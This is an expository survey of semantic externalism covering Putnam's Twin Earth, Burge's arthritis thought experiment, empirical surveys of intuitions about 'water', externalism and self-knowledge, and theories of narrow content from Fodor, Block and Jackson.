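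The water example does not depend on experts, since neither planet had any in 1750, so it is better evidence that the physical world affects meaning by itself. In the elm and beech example, the difference between the trees affects meaning because other speakers can tell them apart. Burge later built a separate argument on this social side of language, about a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis".

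### From words to thoughts

The argument so far concerns only words. Putnam described the two Oscars as duplicates in their thoughts, and one could accept all his claims about "water" and still hold that both men believe the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Colin McGinn with extending the example to mental states in 1977. When Oscar₁ says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H₂O quenches thirst, while Oscar₂'s belief is true if and only if XYZ does. If beliefs with different truth conditions have different contents, the twins' beliefs differ in content.

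Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, thought that a difference in what the twins' beliefs are about was not enough to show that their states of mind differ. Suppose Alfred looks at a sound apple and believes that it is wholesome. If an identical-looking apple with a rotten core had been in its place, his belief would have been false. Burge accepted that Alfred's state of mind would have been the same in both cases, with the same content applied to different apples. If "water" works like "it" or "this", the same is true of the twins, and Twin Earth shows nothing new about the mind.

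Putnam had encouraged this reading by saying that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, which makes it like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference shifts with the context. Fodor relied on much the same idea in 1980 when he allowed twins to share the thought that water is wet.

Burge argued that "water" isn't indexical. Suppose it meant "stuff that is the same liquid as what we call 'water' around here". If Adam travelled to Twin Earth and, still speaking English, called the liquid in a stream "water", he would be right, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But by Putnam's own account he would be wrong. The word's reference changes only from one language to another, which can happen with any word. An indexical such as "this" may have helped to introduce "water", but it does not follow that the word itself is indexical.

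Burge therefore compared Adam's beliefs with his twin's under opaque reports, which capture how a person thinks of something. In his version, scientists on each planet know the chemistry, but Adam and his twin have not heard of it. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Replacing "water" with "H₂O" could make this true report false, so the word conveys how Adam thinks of the stuff. His twin does not hope for water, so we need a new word for what he hopes for, and Burge suggested "twater".

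He gave two reasons for denying that the twin has any thoughts about water. First, the twin has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates as "water", so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Second, if he did have beliefs about water, a great many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that there is some in his glass. Adam's corresponding beliefs would be true, although both men had acquired theirs in parallel and equally successful ways. The twins' beliefs differ even when neither is thinking of a particular sample. If a prankster tells each of them "water lacks oxygen" and each believes it, Adam's new belief is false, but his twin's may be true, since XYZ may contain no oxygen.

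Burge's argument raises a problem for Putnam's definition of a narrow state. Believing that water lacks oxygen does not seem to entail that anything exists outside the believer, so on one natural reading the belief is narrow in Putnam's sense. Yet if Burge is right, twins can differ in whether they hold it. So a state that presupposes nothing outside the thinker need not be fixed by the thinker's internal states. Later discussions of narrow content concern states that are fixed internally.

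### Dierig's repair

Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, accepts Burge's conclusion but rejects both of his reasons for it. Even if the twin has never had contact with water, it does not follow that he could not have acquired the concept. That inference requires a theory of how people acquire concepts, which Burge did not defend. Equally successful beliefs also need not be equally true. If the liquid near Oscar were XYZ, his belief that there was water nearby would be false, but he could drink it and do just as well.

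Dierig's own argument uses a principle from Kripke that connects beliefs with speech. If a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence that translates "p", then that speaker believes that p. The argument goes like this:

1. Oscar's twin sincerely assents to "There is water within one kilometre".
2. In the twin's language this sentence is true, because "water" there refers to XYZ and there is XYZ nearby.
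3. The English sentence with the same words is false of his surroundings, because XYZ is not water.
4. Translation preserves truth value, so the English sentence does not translate the twin's.
5. The correct translation is "There is twater within one kilometre", so this is what the twin believes.

Oscar's twin might still believe both that there is twater nearby and, without being able to express it, that there is water nearby. Oscar would then need both beliefs too for the twins to have the same beliefs. Dierig finds no reason to duplicate beliefs like this. An internalist might suggest that anyone who associates the same images and tests with two concepts has every belief about one that he has about the other. But then someone who cannot tell elms from beeches and believes "this is an elm" would also believe that it is a beech, which is absurd if he knows that they are different kinds of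 tree. Dierig concludes that we should ascribe no more beliefs than we have reason to.

Dierig lists the assumptions he has not defended: that XYZ is not water, that causal connections determine what "water" refers to, Kripke's principle, and that translation preserves truth value. An internalist may also object to the final step. Dierig finds no reason to credit the twins with a shared belief, but most internalists think there is a reason, because the twins do the same things when they are thirsty. They need not put two concepts in each head to say this. They can say that each twin has one concept, and that "water" and "twater" are our two ways of reporting it. Dierig considers a version of this proposal from Brian Loar, and answers that to say "Oscar's twin does not believe that there is water within one kilometre" is to deny the twin every content that those words could report. But he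 asserts that sentence on the ground that nothing calls for ascribing the belief, and Loar's side disputes this.

### Is the example a fair one?

Anyone who thinks that XYZ is another kind of water will reject the argument. Peter Unger suggested in 1984 that it might be, depending on how one fills in the story. Burge did not argue that XYZ is not water, because he thought this more obvious than any argument he could give. He added that anyone who counts XYZ as water will have to take the same view of aluminium and helium, which he found completely implausible. Others have asked whether Putnam was entitled to his verdict. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's view that substances have essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without essences he could not support his intuition about Twin Earth.

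The twins are also not internal duplicates, because the human body is about 60 per cent water, so Oscar₁ is full of H₂O and Oscar₂ is full of XYZ. The usual repair is to change the example. Burge pointed out that it works equally well with aluminium, which need not be in the twins' bodies, and in a version that Dierig describes, Twin Earth has a metal that looks like aluminium but has a different structure. This removes the difficulty and also makes it harder to say that both substances are the same stuff. In Burge's version, though, scientists on each planet already know what their metal is, so the example doesn't isolate the role of the physical world as neatly as the story set in 1750. Burge accepted this and said that the physical difference affects the twins' minds through their communities.

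Twenty years after the essay, Putnam said he was still surprised by how quickly his view had spread. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, agreed that this was surprising, because she thought the whole set-up was faulty. She began with Burge's example of a man who sees small shadows on a wall while his twin sees cracks that look just like them. Neither is disposed to check which they are. Burge held that one man acquires the concept of a shadow and the other the concept of a crack. Farkas replied that both acquire a single, coarser concept covering shadows and cracks, which she called "crackdow". Otherwise, a person who had seen only cracks less than half a centimetre deep would have a concept that excluded deeper ones, even if he had never cared about depth. Any samples a person meets will share countless accidental features, which cannot all shape the person's concept.

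Farkas presented the lesson as a dilemma. If the hidden structure of water matters to how the twins classify liquids, this shows up in their outlook, and so inside them. If it does not matter to them, it makes no difference to their concepts. She granted a middle case, in which people know about molecules in general but not which ones water has, and intend "water" to refer to whatever has the same structure as this liquid. The twins then share an outlook but refer to different things. She said that this was only the familiar behaviour of indexicals, all of which could be explained through reference to oneself. Oscar₁ refers to himself by "I" wherever he is, so nothing external is involved.

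This last step is the weak one. Had Oscar₁ grown up on Twin Earth, he would still have been Oscar₁ and "I" would still have referred to him, but "this liquid" would have referred to XYZ because his surroundings would have been different. Her criticism of Burge's shadows is stronger, and it implies that the water example works only for people who care, at least implicitly, about what a liquid is made of. Farkas mentioned that a number of people she had met didn't share Putnam's intuition at all, and one can test whether most speakers do.

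### What ordinary speakers say

In *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people recruited online a short story about a Twin Earth sample of gold, water or a tiger. The sample always differed from the familiar kind in its hidden nature, but for some participants it looked and behaved like the real thing, and for others it did not. Participants then chose among three statements: that the sample was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was "not truly" one at all. The 391 people who passed both comprehension checks answered as follows.

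| Sample | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of the people who read about the lookalike liquid flatly agreed with Putnam that it is not water. But 79 per cent chose a statement implying that it is not water in at least one sense, and 75 per cent chose one implying that it is water in at least one sense. These groups overlap because many people chose a mixed statement, that the liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Some of them may have meant only that people could loosely call the liquid "water". In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves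 of the mixed statement separately. Those who read about lookalikes agreed weakly with both on average, with ratings of 4.73 and 4.39 out of 7, where 4 is neutral.

Tobia and colleagues also found that people were more willing to count the samples as gold, tigers or water under a town's regulations, such as a rule against unapproved home pools of water, than under a university's rule about materials for science tests. A similar experiment about genetically modified salmon gave the same pattern among 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. This fits a proposal by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, that words for natural kinds sometimes refer through their causal history and sometimes through a description, depending on the conversation. Another possibility is that people were judging whether the town's rule ought to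 apply to a pool of XYZ, rather than whether XYZ is water.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three in which speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central, and judged new samples by degrees, according to their similarity to familiar ones. For *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), 600 people answered three types of questions about lookalike samples. The results were consistent with underlying nature being all that counts, and did not support the idea that natural kind terms have two extensions. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) compared chemists with laypeople, and found that the chemists partly fitted Putnam's picture, while the fact that water is H₂O probably mattered less for laypeople.

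These results weaken the defence of premise 4 that everybody finds it obvious, but they weaken the premise itself less. If "water" has two senses, twins who use it in the sense tied to hidden structure still refer to different liquids, and Putnam needed only one such pair. If linguistic labour is divided as he thought, we should also expect many speakers to be poor judges of what their own words refer to, and Putnam would have expected chemists to be better ones. For reasons like these, *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends testing theories of reference against how people use words instead of their intuitions about cases.

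The surveys bear even less directly on belief. Participants judged whether a sample was water, and someone could say it was not and still think, as Putnam apparently did, that Oscar and his twin have the same thoughts. To study belief content, researchers would have to ask participants whether the twins believe the same thing. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noam Chomsky would count the answers only as data about how people ordinarily talk about minds, and Robert Cummins would leave it to psychologists to find out what beliefs are.

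## Burge's argument from the linguistic community

Putnam's argument was about words, and other philosophers extended it to beliefs. Burge's argument in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) was about beliefs from the start. He thought philosophers had concentrated on the individual, whether they looked for the mind inside the person, as Descartes did, or in the person's behaviour, as the behaviourists did. His argument against both approaches depends on how other people use a word.

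### The patient and his doctor

A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition he could have found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

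Burge then asks us to imagine that the man's life had been physically the same up to the moment when he first reported his fear. He has the same diseases and pains, and the same words run through his head. He picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and never heard anything to suggest whether it applied to thighs. But in this case doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so the use that was mistaken before is now standard.

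In the third step, Burge claims that the man in the imagined situation probably has no beliefs about arthritis. In that community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, because it also applies to other ailments, and the man has no other word for arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion. So he doesn't believe that he has had arthritis for years, or that his father had it. Philosophers usually call the broader category "tharthritis", and the man correctly believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh.

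If p is the patient, w₁ the actual world and w₂ the imagined one, then

**Int(p, w₁) = Int(p, w₂), but Att(p, w₁) ≠ Att(p, w₂)**

and this is exactly the kind of case that internalists say is impossible.

### How far the argument reaches

Unlike Putnam's thought experiment, which needs a hidden chemical difference between two planets, Burge's needs no physical difference in the things the man is thinking about, because he has the same ailment in the same thigh in both situations. It therefore avoids the difficulty that human bodies are mostly water. The man's belief about what the ailment is differs between the two situations. An internalist can't explain this by saying that he applies a single content to two different objects, as one could about the two apples in Burge's later discussion of Putnam, because there is only one ailment.

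The argument also doesn't require a natural kind. Someone may believe that a contract has to be in writing, and lawyers can correct him even though contracts have no hidden structure for scientists to discover. Philosophers who suspect that XYZ is a kind of water, or that "water" has two senses, therefore still have to answer Burge's argument.

Burge pointed out that his thought experiment also works in reverse, so the contents of a competent speaker's thoughts depend on the community just as those of someone who makes mistakes do. Suppose that a patient understands "arthritis" perfectly well and believes, correctly, that it occurs only in joints. If we leave him as he is and change his community to the one with the broader usage, he now misunderstands the word, and his belief about where the ailment occurs becomes false.

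Burge later gave several more arguments, including one about perception that drew on David Marr's theory of vision. In one from 1986, a man knows what "sofa" means but has come to suspect, on misleading evidence, that sofas are works of art or religious objects rather than furniture. In the imagined alternative, the things people call "sofas" are not furniture, and his suspicion is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, these arguments share the idea that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. For any mistake they make, we can then imagine surroundings in which the same words would express a true thought about something else.

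The argument may not extend to every thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that something exists. It is hard to imagine an internal duplicate of this person who lacks that belief, even if people around the duplicate use "something" and "exists" slightly differently.

### Deference and incomplete understanding

If the actual patient does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, there is no difference between the two situations to explain. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, concludes that the comparison with the imagined community illustrates Burge's point rather than establishing it. Once Burge has established that a man who misunderstands "arthritis" can still have the beliefs that the word expresses for everyone else, he has shown that other people help to determine what the man believes.

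Burge therefore relies on the possibility of incomplete understanding, which is having thoughts that involve a concept one has not mastered. This seems very common. Many people worry about inflation or hope to get a mortgage without being able to say exactly what either is. They can do so because of deference, which is using a word with the meaning it has for others, including experts. The patient defers when he accepts the doctor's correction instead of protesting that he was using "arthritis" in his own sense.

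The man need not actually be corrected. Burge said that he might as well have dropped dead as soon as he expressed his fear. The argument relies on his disposition to accept correction, which he has in both situations. Deference is therefore something inside him that his two versions share, and the difference comes from the people he defers to. An internalist can accept this and suggest that psychologists should study the shared disposition, together with whatever else the two versions have in common.

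Deference to the community's usage has limits. In another of Burge's examples, someone thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and says that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. Nobody would conclude that he believes he has been drinking apes. Sakai, in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, distinguishes incomplete understanding from linguistic errors like this one and from unorthodox theories like the one about sofas. We take the patient at his word largely because most of what he says about arthritis is true, whereas the man with the fruit drink seems to say nothing true about orangutans when he uses the word. In intermediate cases, it is hard to say how many mistakes a person can make before we should stop taking his words literally.

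### Reinterpreting the patient

Some internalists reply that the patient's false belief is about a word, namely that "arthritis" applies to the trouble in his thigh. Burge agreed that the patient may well believe this, but saw no reason to deny that he also believes he has arthritis there. The patient's fear, for instance, is about a disease rather than a word. The reply also addresses only the mistaken belief. The patient's belief that his father had arthritis involves no mistake, yet according to Burge he would not have had it in the other community.

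The internalist could go further and say that all the beliefs the patient expresses with the word "arthritis" are about whatever people around him call "arthritis". Both versions of him could then have the same beliefs. But a French patient who had never heard the English word could not share any of them. The doctor presumably could not share them either, because he does not think of arthritis merely as what doctors call "arthritis".

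In another reply, Tim Crane argued in 1991 that we have no reason to credit the patient with different concepts in the two situations, since his dispositions are exactly the same in both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Crane's view, the patient has the concept of tharthritis in both situations. He believes, truly, that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and in the actual situation he merely chooses the wrong word to say so. Nicholas Georgalis also thought that the patient's beliefs are the same in both situations, but held that they are about arthritis.

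Burge's best evidence against Crane is the patient's response to the doctor's correction. If the patient had believed that he had tharthritis in his thigh, nothing the doctor said would have counted against that belief, and he should have kept it and changed his vocabulary. Instead he asks what might be wrong with his thigh, as people do when a doctor has ruled out their diagnosis. Burge also thought we should have a "methodological bias in favor of taking natural discourse literally" unless there is a special reason not to, as there is with the orangutans. If every misunderstanding gave a person a private concept, the patient and his doctor would not even agree that arthritis is painful.

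Pitt answers that the patient's misunderstanding is itself a special reason. The report that the man believes he has arthritis in his thigh may not be literally true, even though it is natural to say. We usually report people's beliefs to predict what they will do, and a rough report is good enough for that.

Whether the example supports Crane or Burge depends largely on how the man responds to the doctor. If he still thinks he has the same disease in his thigh as in his wrists, and simply stops calling it "arthritis", he has corrected only his use of a word, as Crane would expect. If he concludes that he must have two different diseases, he has changed his mind about his thigh, as Burge would expect. One can imagine either response, but the patient Burge described seems to give the second, and Burge needs only one such case.

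Åsa Wikforss questioned both sides' assumption that the patient's error is not an ordinary empirical one. Perhaps it is simply a medical fact that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the man has got it wrong. If so, it is easy to accept that he has beliefs about arthritis, but less obvious that he would lack them in the other community, whose members might have the same concept and different medical opinions. Burge tried to exclude this possibility by stipulating that the two communities define the word differently and so correctly apply it to different ailments.

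### Loar on what belief reports leave out

Brian Loar accepted that Burge's reports of what the patient believes are true. He denied that such reports capture the content that explains behaviour.

In one version of his argument, Jane calls the ailment in her thigh "arthritis", as Burge's patient does. She then learns French, including the word "arthrite", which she correctly takes to apply only to joints. She doesn't realise that "arthrite" is the French for "arthritis", and she thinks that she has arthrite in her knee. "Jane believes that she has arthritis" now seems to report both beliefs correctly, yet they lead her to do different things. If a French doctor offers her a cure for arthrite, she will accept it and go on looking for a cure for her thigh.

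Loar concluded that a belief has two kinds of content. Its social content is what the "that"-clause of a report expresses, and it depends on the public meanings of the words. Its psychological content is how the thinker conceives of things, which explains what she does. Burge's argument would then show only that social content depends on the community. This also complicates Fodor's case for explaining behaviour with opaque reports, because an opaque report containing "arthritis" does not distinguish Jane's two beliefs.

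Robert Stalnaker and Bryan Frances replied that psychological content, as Loar understood it, might still be wide. Jane's case shows that she thinks of one disease in two ways, but each way of thinking might depend in part on the speakers from whom she learned the word. To show that these ways of thinking are independent of her surroundings, Loar needs a further argument that twins must conceive of things in the same way.

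Pitt, an internalist, objects to giving one belief two contents. He imagines a man, Paul, who thinks that some of the animals people call "cats" are giant salamanders in disguise. Paul sees what he takes to be one of them and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt Lydia reports that he believes there is a cat in the neighbours' yard. If her report is literally true, according to Loar a single belief of Paul's has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there, although Paul knows that nothing can be both. Loar could answer that these are two ways of classifying one belief for different purposes, and that only the psychological one bears on whether Paul is rational. But he would have to explain why we learn anything about Paul's mind from the social classification.

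### Knowing what one thinks

Burge's patient cannot tell by reflection which community he lives in. If his beliefs depend on his community, it is unclear how he can know what he believes. We normally suppose that people know much of what they think without needing evidence. Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) gives the example of thinking "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" and knowing immediately that this is what one thought.

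Externalists can reply that a person can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, even though she has not checked whether it is counterfeit and could not recognise a good counterfeit. She doesn't need to rule out counterfeits if there are none around. Similarly, people who have never been near Twin Earth may not need to rule out that they are thinking about XYZ.

The slow-switching thought experiment is designed to make that possibility matter. Suppose that someone secretly moves a man back and forth between Earth and a twin planet where "arthritis" means tharthritis, leaving him in each place for a long time. Most externalists agree that the contents of his thoughts would eventually change to fit wherever he was living, though he would not notice the change. The words "I have arthritis" would run through his head just as before, but they would express a different thought. Since the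 other thought is now a real possibility for him, it seems he has to rule it out to know what he is thinking, and he cannot do that by reflection.

Burge replied in a 1988 paper, from which *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quotes the main passages. He considered thoughts such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Thinking this involves thinking that writing requires concentration, so the thought makes itself true. The thinker cannot get the content wrong either, because the thought about his thought contains the original thought and inherits its content. While the switched man is on Earth, he thinks that he is thinking that arthritis is painful. Once his concepts have changed on the other planet, he thinks that he is thinking that tharthritis is painful. He cannot tell the two situations apart, but he doesn't need to in order to be right both times.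 This kind of judgement includes the thing it is about, unlike a judgement about a coin, which is separate from the coin and so can be mistaken about which coin it is.

Boghossian objected that very little of our self-knowledge is like this. Someone can judge that he fears that arthritis has spread to his thigh without fearing it, so that judgement does not make itself true. Neither does a judgement about what one was thinking a moment ago. Boghossian is right about these cases, but part of Burge's answer still holds. The man may be wrong about whether he fears something or merely suspects it, but as long as his fear and his judgement about it involve the same concept, he will not mistake a fear about tharthritis for one about arthritis.

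Boghossian's other objection concerned memory. Suppose that the man later learns about the switches and wonders what he was thinking on a certain day.

1. If he has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew on that day.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know whether his thought that day was about arthritis or tharthritis.
4. So he did not know on that day either.

The first premise is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes Anthony Brueckner's reply that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know that there is a barn in the area, then no longer know it after entering a region full of fake barns. Learning about the switches could affect the man in the same way. Burge later rejected the third premise. He argued that memory, when it works properly, preserves the content of the original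 thought, so the man can still remember what he thought even if he can't say how it differs from a thought about tharthritis.

Some philosophers cited in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* have argued that switching may be fairly common if content depends on linguistic communities, which would be inconvenient for externalists. For example, "chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between British and American English. If an American who can't tell the two plants apart moves to Britain, the thoughts she expresses with "chicory" might gradually come to be about the other plant without her noticing.

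### McKinsey's deduction

McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that externalism and self-knowledge conflict even if nobody is ever switched. Let E be whatever fact about the outside world Oscar's thought about water is supposed to require. McKinsey said that these three claims cannot all be true:

1. Oscar knows a priori, which here means without investigating the world, that he is thinking that water is wet.
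2. That Oscar is thinking that water is wet conceptually implies E.
3. Oscar can find out E only by investigating the world.

One claim conceptually implies another if a person can deduce the second from the first using only premises knowable a priori. So if 1 and 2 are true, Oscar can deduce a fact about his surroundings without investigating them, contrary to 3.

Burge had defended a weaker kind of dependence. Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can know that he exists without being able to deduce that she did. His thought might depend on water in a similar way. McKinsey replied that if externalists meant only this, their view would be trivial. Everything true of Oscar depends on his mother in this sense, so all his mental states would be wide. Brueckner suggested an intermediate position, that a thought about water may depend on something specific to its content, such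 as water, as well as on things that all Oscar's thoughts depend on, such as his mother. This claim is substantial, and it does not imply that Oscar could discover the dependence by reflection.

It is also hard to say what E would be. Burge did not think water has to exist for someone to think about it, since a chemist in a world without water might arrive at the concept by theorising about H₂O. In the arthritis case, E would presumably be that other people have the concept. But a solitary thinker could work out the idea of a disease of the joints for himself. The patient would have to know that he doesn't fully understand the concept and so relies on other people for it, and he does not know this until the doctor tells him.

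Martin Davies and Crispin Wright argued instead that even if Oscar can know both premises by reflection, deducing E from them gives him no new reason to believe E, because he had to take E for granted in accepting the premises.

Internalists may have a similar problem. Boghossian pointed out that on the usual internalist account, a thought is about water and not gin because of its causal role, meaning how it interacts with other thoughts and leads to action. People have to observe what happens over time to find out what something causes, and can't merely inspect it, so it is just as unclear how someone could know directly that he was thinking about water.

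## Narrow content as what twins share

An internalist can accept that Putnam and Burge were right about ordinary belief reports and still think that twins share a kind of content. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagined standing in front of a swimming pool with his trousers on fire, thinking that the pool is full of water and that water puts out fires. His twin on Twin Earth thinks the same words in front of a pool of XYZ. Block was inclined to agree with Putnam and Burge that the two men's thoughts differ in content. But both men jump in, and it seems that part of the explanation should be the same.

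Narrow content is supposed to be the part of a belief's content that twins share. It depends only on the thinker's internal states, so any internal duplicate has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "moderate internalism" for the view that many beliefs have a narrow content as well as the wide content that ordinary reports express. This view appealed to realists about belief, especially those who, like Fodor, argued that twins must share whatever causes their behaviour. They wanted narrow content to explain why twins act alike and, together with the facts about each twin's surroundings, to determine the different wide contents of their beliefs. They disagreed about what sort of thing could do both, and about whether it would have truth conditions of its own.

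### From "I" to "water"

The first proposal took the word "I" as its model. When Sam and Misha each say "I'm ill", their statements have different truth conditions, but the sentence has one meaning in English, and both of them know it. The philosopher David Kaplan therefore distinguished the content of an expression on a particular occasion from its character, which is a function from the context of use to the content:

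**character of "I'm ill": c ↦ the condition that the speaker in c is ill**

Something like character also seems to matter more than content for explaining behaviour. Block would leap aside if he thought "I am in danger of being run over", but might not if he thought "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", because he might believe that he was Napoleon. Both thoughts ascribe the same property to the same man. Conversely, two people who each think "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion, although each is wrong about a different person.

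Kaplan did not think that this would work for names or for words like "water", which he took to have the same content in every context. In 1982 Stephen White extended the idea to thoughts, with a complication that matters for "water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, White distinguished the context in which a thinker acquired a thought from the context in which the thought occurs. If a is the context of acquisition and o the context of occurrence, the thought's "partial character" is a function P such that

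**P(a)(o) = the wide content of a thought acquired in a and occurring in o**

Suppose Oscar grows up on Earth, travels to Twin Earth, looks at a stream and thinks "there is water in front of me". His thought is about H₂O because he learned about water on Earth, and it is about the stream because that is what he is now facing, so it is false. This avoids Burge's objection to treating "water" as an indexical, because the place where a traveller acquired the concept stays the same when his surroundings change.

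In 1980 Fodor had left open what Sam and Misha share. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function N from contexts to truth conditions. N needs only one context, provided that it includes both the thinker's history and his present surroundings. In White's terms, N(c) = P(c)(c). For the thought "water is wet", some values of N are as follows.

| Context c | What "water" thoughts are about in c | N(c): the thought is true if and only if |
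|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | H₂O is wet |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ is wet |
| A planet whose lakes contain some of each | anything that is H₂O or XYZ | H₂O and XYZ are both wet |

The third row follows Putnam's account of natural kinds. If the stuff people called "water" had turned out to be partly H₂O and partly XYZ, the word would have referred to both. Internal duplicates in these three places share the whole function and differ only in which row applies to them.

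All three thoughts in the table are true, but the same function can yield a true thought in one place and a false one in another. Block described a teenage girl who thinks "Michael Jackson struts" and her twin on Twin Earth, whose hero is a different man with the same name and looks. If the twin's hero can't strut and a stuntman does it for him, only the first girl's thought is true. The function by itself therefore has no truth condition. If a lake is full of XYZ, whether the thought "that lake is full of water" is true depends on whether Oscar or his twin is thinking it.

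Fodor accepted this. He called his view "a 'no content' account of narrow content" in a passage that Stich used as an epigraph to *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He added that the view was still "fully intentionalist", and that he was prepared to give Stich "everything except what he wants". Stich wanted psychologists to stop appealing to content. Fodor could reply that they were still appealing to it, because a narrow content determines an ordinary truth condition once the thinker is in a particular environment. His account was meant to let psychologists treat twins alike while still explaining people's actions by their beliefs.

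Almost any function from contexts to truth conditions fits Fodor's definition, and the definition does not tell us what in a thinker's head makes a thought's narrow content one function instead of another. Loar's objection to the mapping account shows why this matters. According to Balog's *Introduction to Consciousness and Content; a book of essays by Brian Loar*, Loar thought that "gin is delicious" and "vodka is delicious" would have the same narrow content, because in both cases the function would take each context to whatever liquid lies at the start of a certain kind of causal path leading to the thought. Balog answers that it is unclear why Loar assumed the function would be this crude. Whether it is this crude depends on how much of the thinker's conception of gin helps to determine it.

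### Two factors

Block thought that conceptual role determines the function. A representation's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning and decision-making and, more generally, in getting from sensory input to behaviour. Suppose that some inner symbol joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal", and that the resulting representation behaves like this:

- When it interacts with "Felix is a cat", the thinker tends to form "Felix is an animal".
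- When it interacts with "Felix is not an animal", the thinker tends to form "Felix is not a cat".
- When it interacts with the question "Is Felix an animal?", the thinker tends to search for "Felix is a cat".

The symbol then expresses "if … then". One can describe all these interactions without mentioning what the symbol means or anything outside the thinker. Block (1997) made explicit in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that the role also includes what a thought would have caused if the thinker's other states or stimuli had been different.

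Only some of a representation's effects are part of its conceptual role. Block compared conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which consists of the causes and effects of herring that involve people eating them. Herring may occasionally amuse penguins, but that isn't part of their culinary role. Similarly, if you take longer than I do to draw an inference, our representations may still have the same conceptual role.

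Conceptual role is the internal factor in Block's theory. The external factor is the relation between representations and what they refer to. Block left others to decide whether a causal theory or another kind explains this relation best. He suggested that the external factor might also account for Burge's arthritis case, if the patient's word "arthritis" gets its reference partly through people who know more about the disease than he does. Otherwise the theory might need a third, social factor.

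Twins can share conceptual roles only if the roles stop at the skin. Gilbert Harman let them extend further. For him, a concept is the concept of red partly because of its role in perceiving red objects. Block called these roles "long-armed" and his own "short-armed", and he argued that Harman was only rebuilding a theory of reference under another name. In one of Block's examples, a traveller from Earth lands in a body of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". His word "water" is then causally connected to XYZ, which suggests that his message is true. Harman agreed with Putnam that it is false, so he had to say that the role depends on the traveller's normal surroundings. Block replied that the part of Harman's roles inside the skin is the internal factor in Block's own theory, and the part outside looks like its external factor.

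Block thought that the two factors were related, and he used an example of Kripke's to show how. Suppose we discovered that the Bible's stories about Moses were all false, and that an Egyptian fig merchant had spread them about himself. We would conclude that Moses had not done those things, not that he had never existed. According to Block, this is a fact about the conceptual role of names. We use "Moses" for whoever has the right causal connection to our use of the name, even if he doesn't fit our description of him. This aspect of the name's role is in our heads, but it does not determine who Moses was. Similarly, the role of "water" determines how the word gets its reference, and so determines Fodor's function, but whether the word refers to H₂O or XYZ depends on the surroundings.

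Like Fodor's function, a conceptual role has no truth condition of its own. A belief is true or false only because it also has the external factor. Block did not mind whether readers counted conceptual role as a kind of content, and he offered "narrow determinant of meaning" as an alternative term.

Block wanted to explain more than why twins act alike, including what people learn when they learn a word and how grasping a meaning can affect what a brain does. If having the concept of a dog is having a representation with a certain role, then a child learns "dog" when the word comes to play that role, which explains why she can then use it. This explanation is attractive but incomplete, because Block could not say when two people's representations have the same role. For example, one person may infer "dangerous" from "tiger" while another does not. He suspected that a developed theory would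 replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

### Descriptions

The descriptive account gives a more familiar answer to what twins share. Oscar, who knows no chemistry, thinks of water as roughly the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here, and so does his twin. On this account, that description is the narrow content of their concepts, and they both believe that the liquid it describes is wet. The description fits H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. It needs the words "around here" because, if both planets exist, the rest of it fits both liquids.

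Frank Jackson defended an account of this kind in 1998. According to Balog, he agreed with Block that the internal side of a concept is its role in inference, but he thought that descriptions associated with the concept can capture that role. The descriptions specify what someone understands when she grasps the concept, and they were meant to show why her thoughts and actions make sense given what she believes. They also distinguish gin from vodka for anyone who thinks the two drinks taste different.

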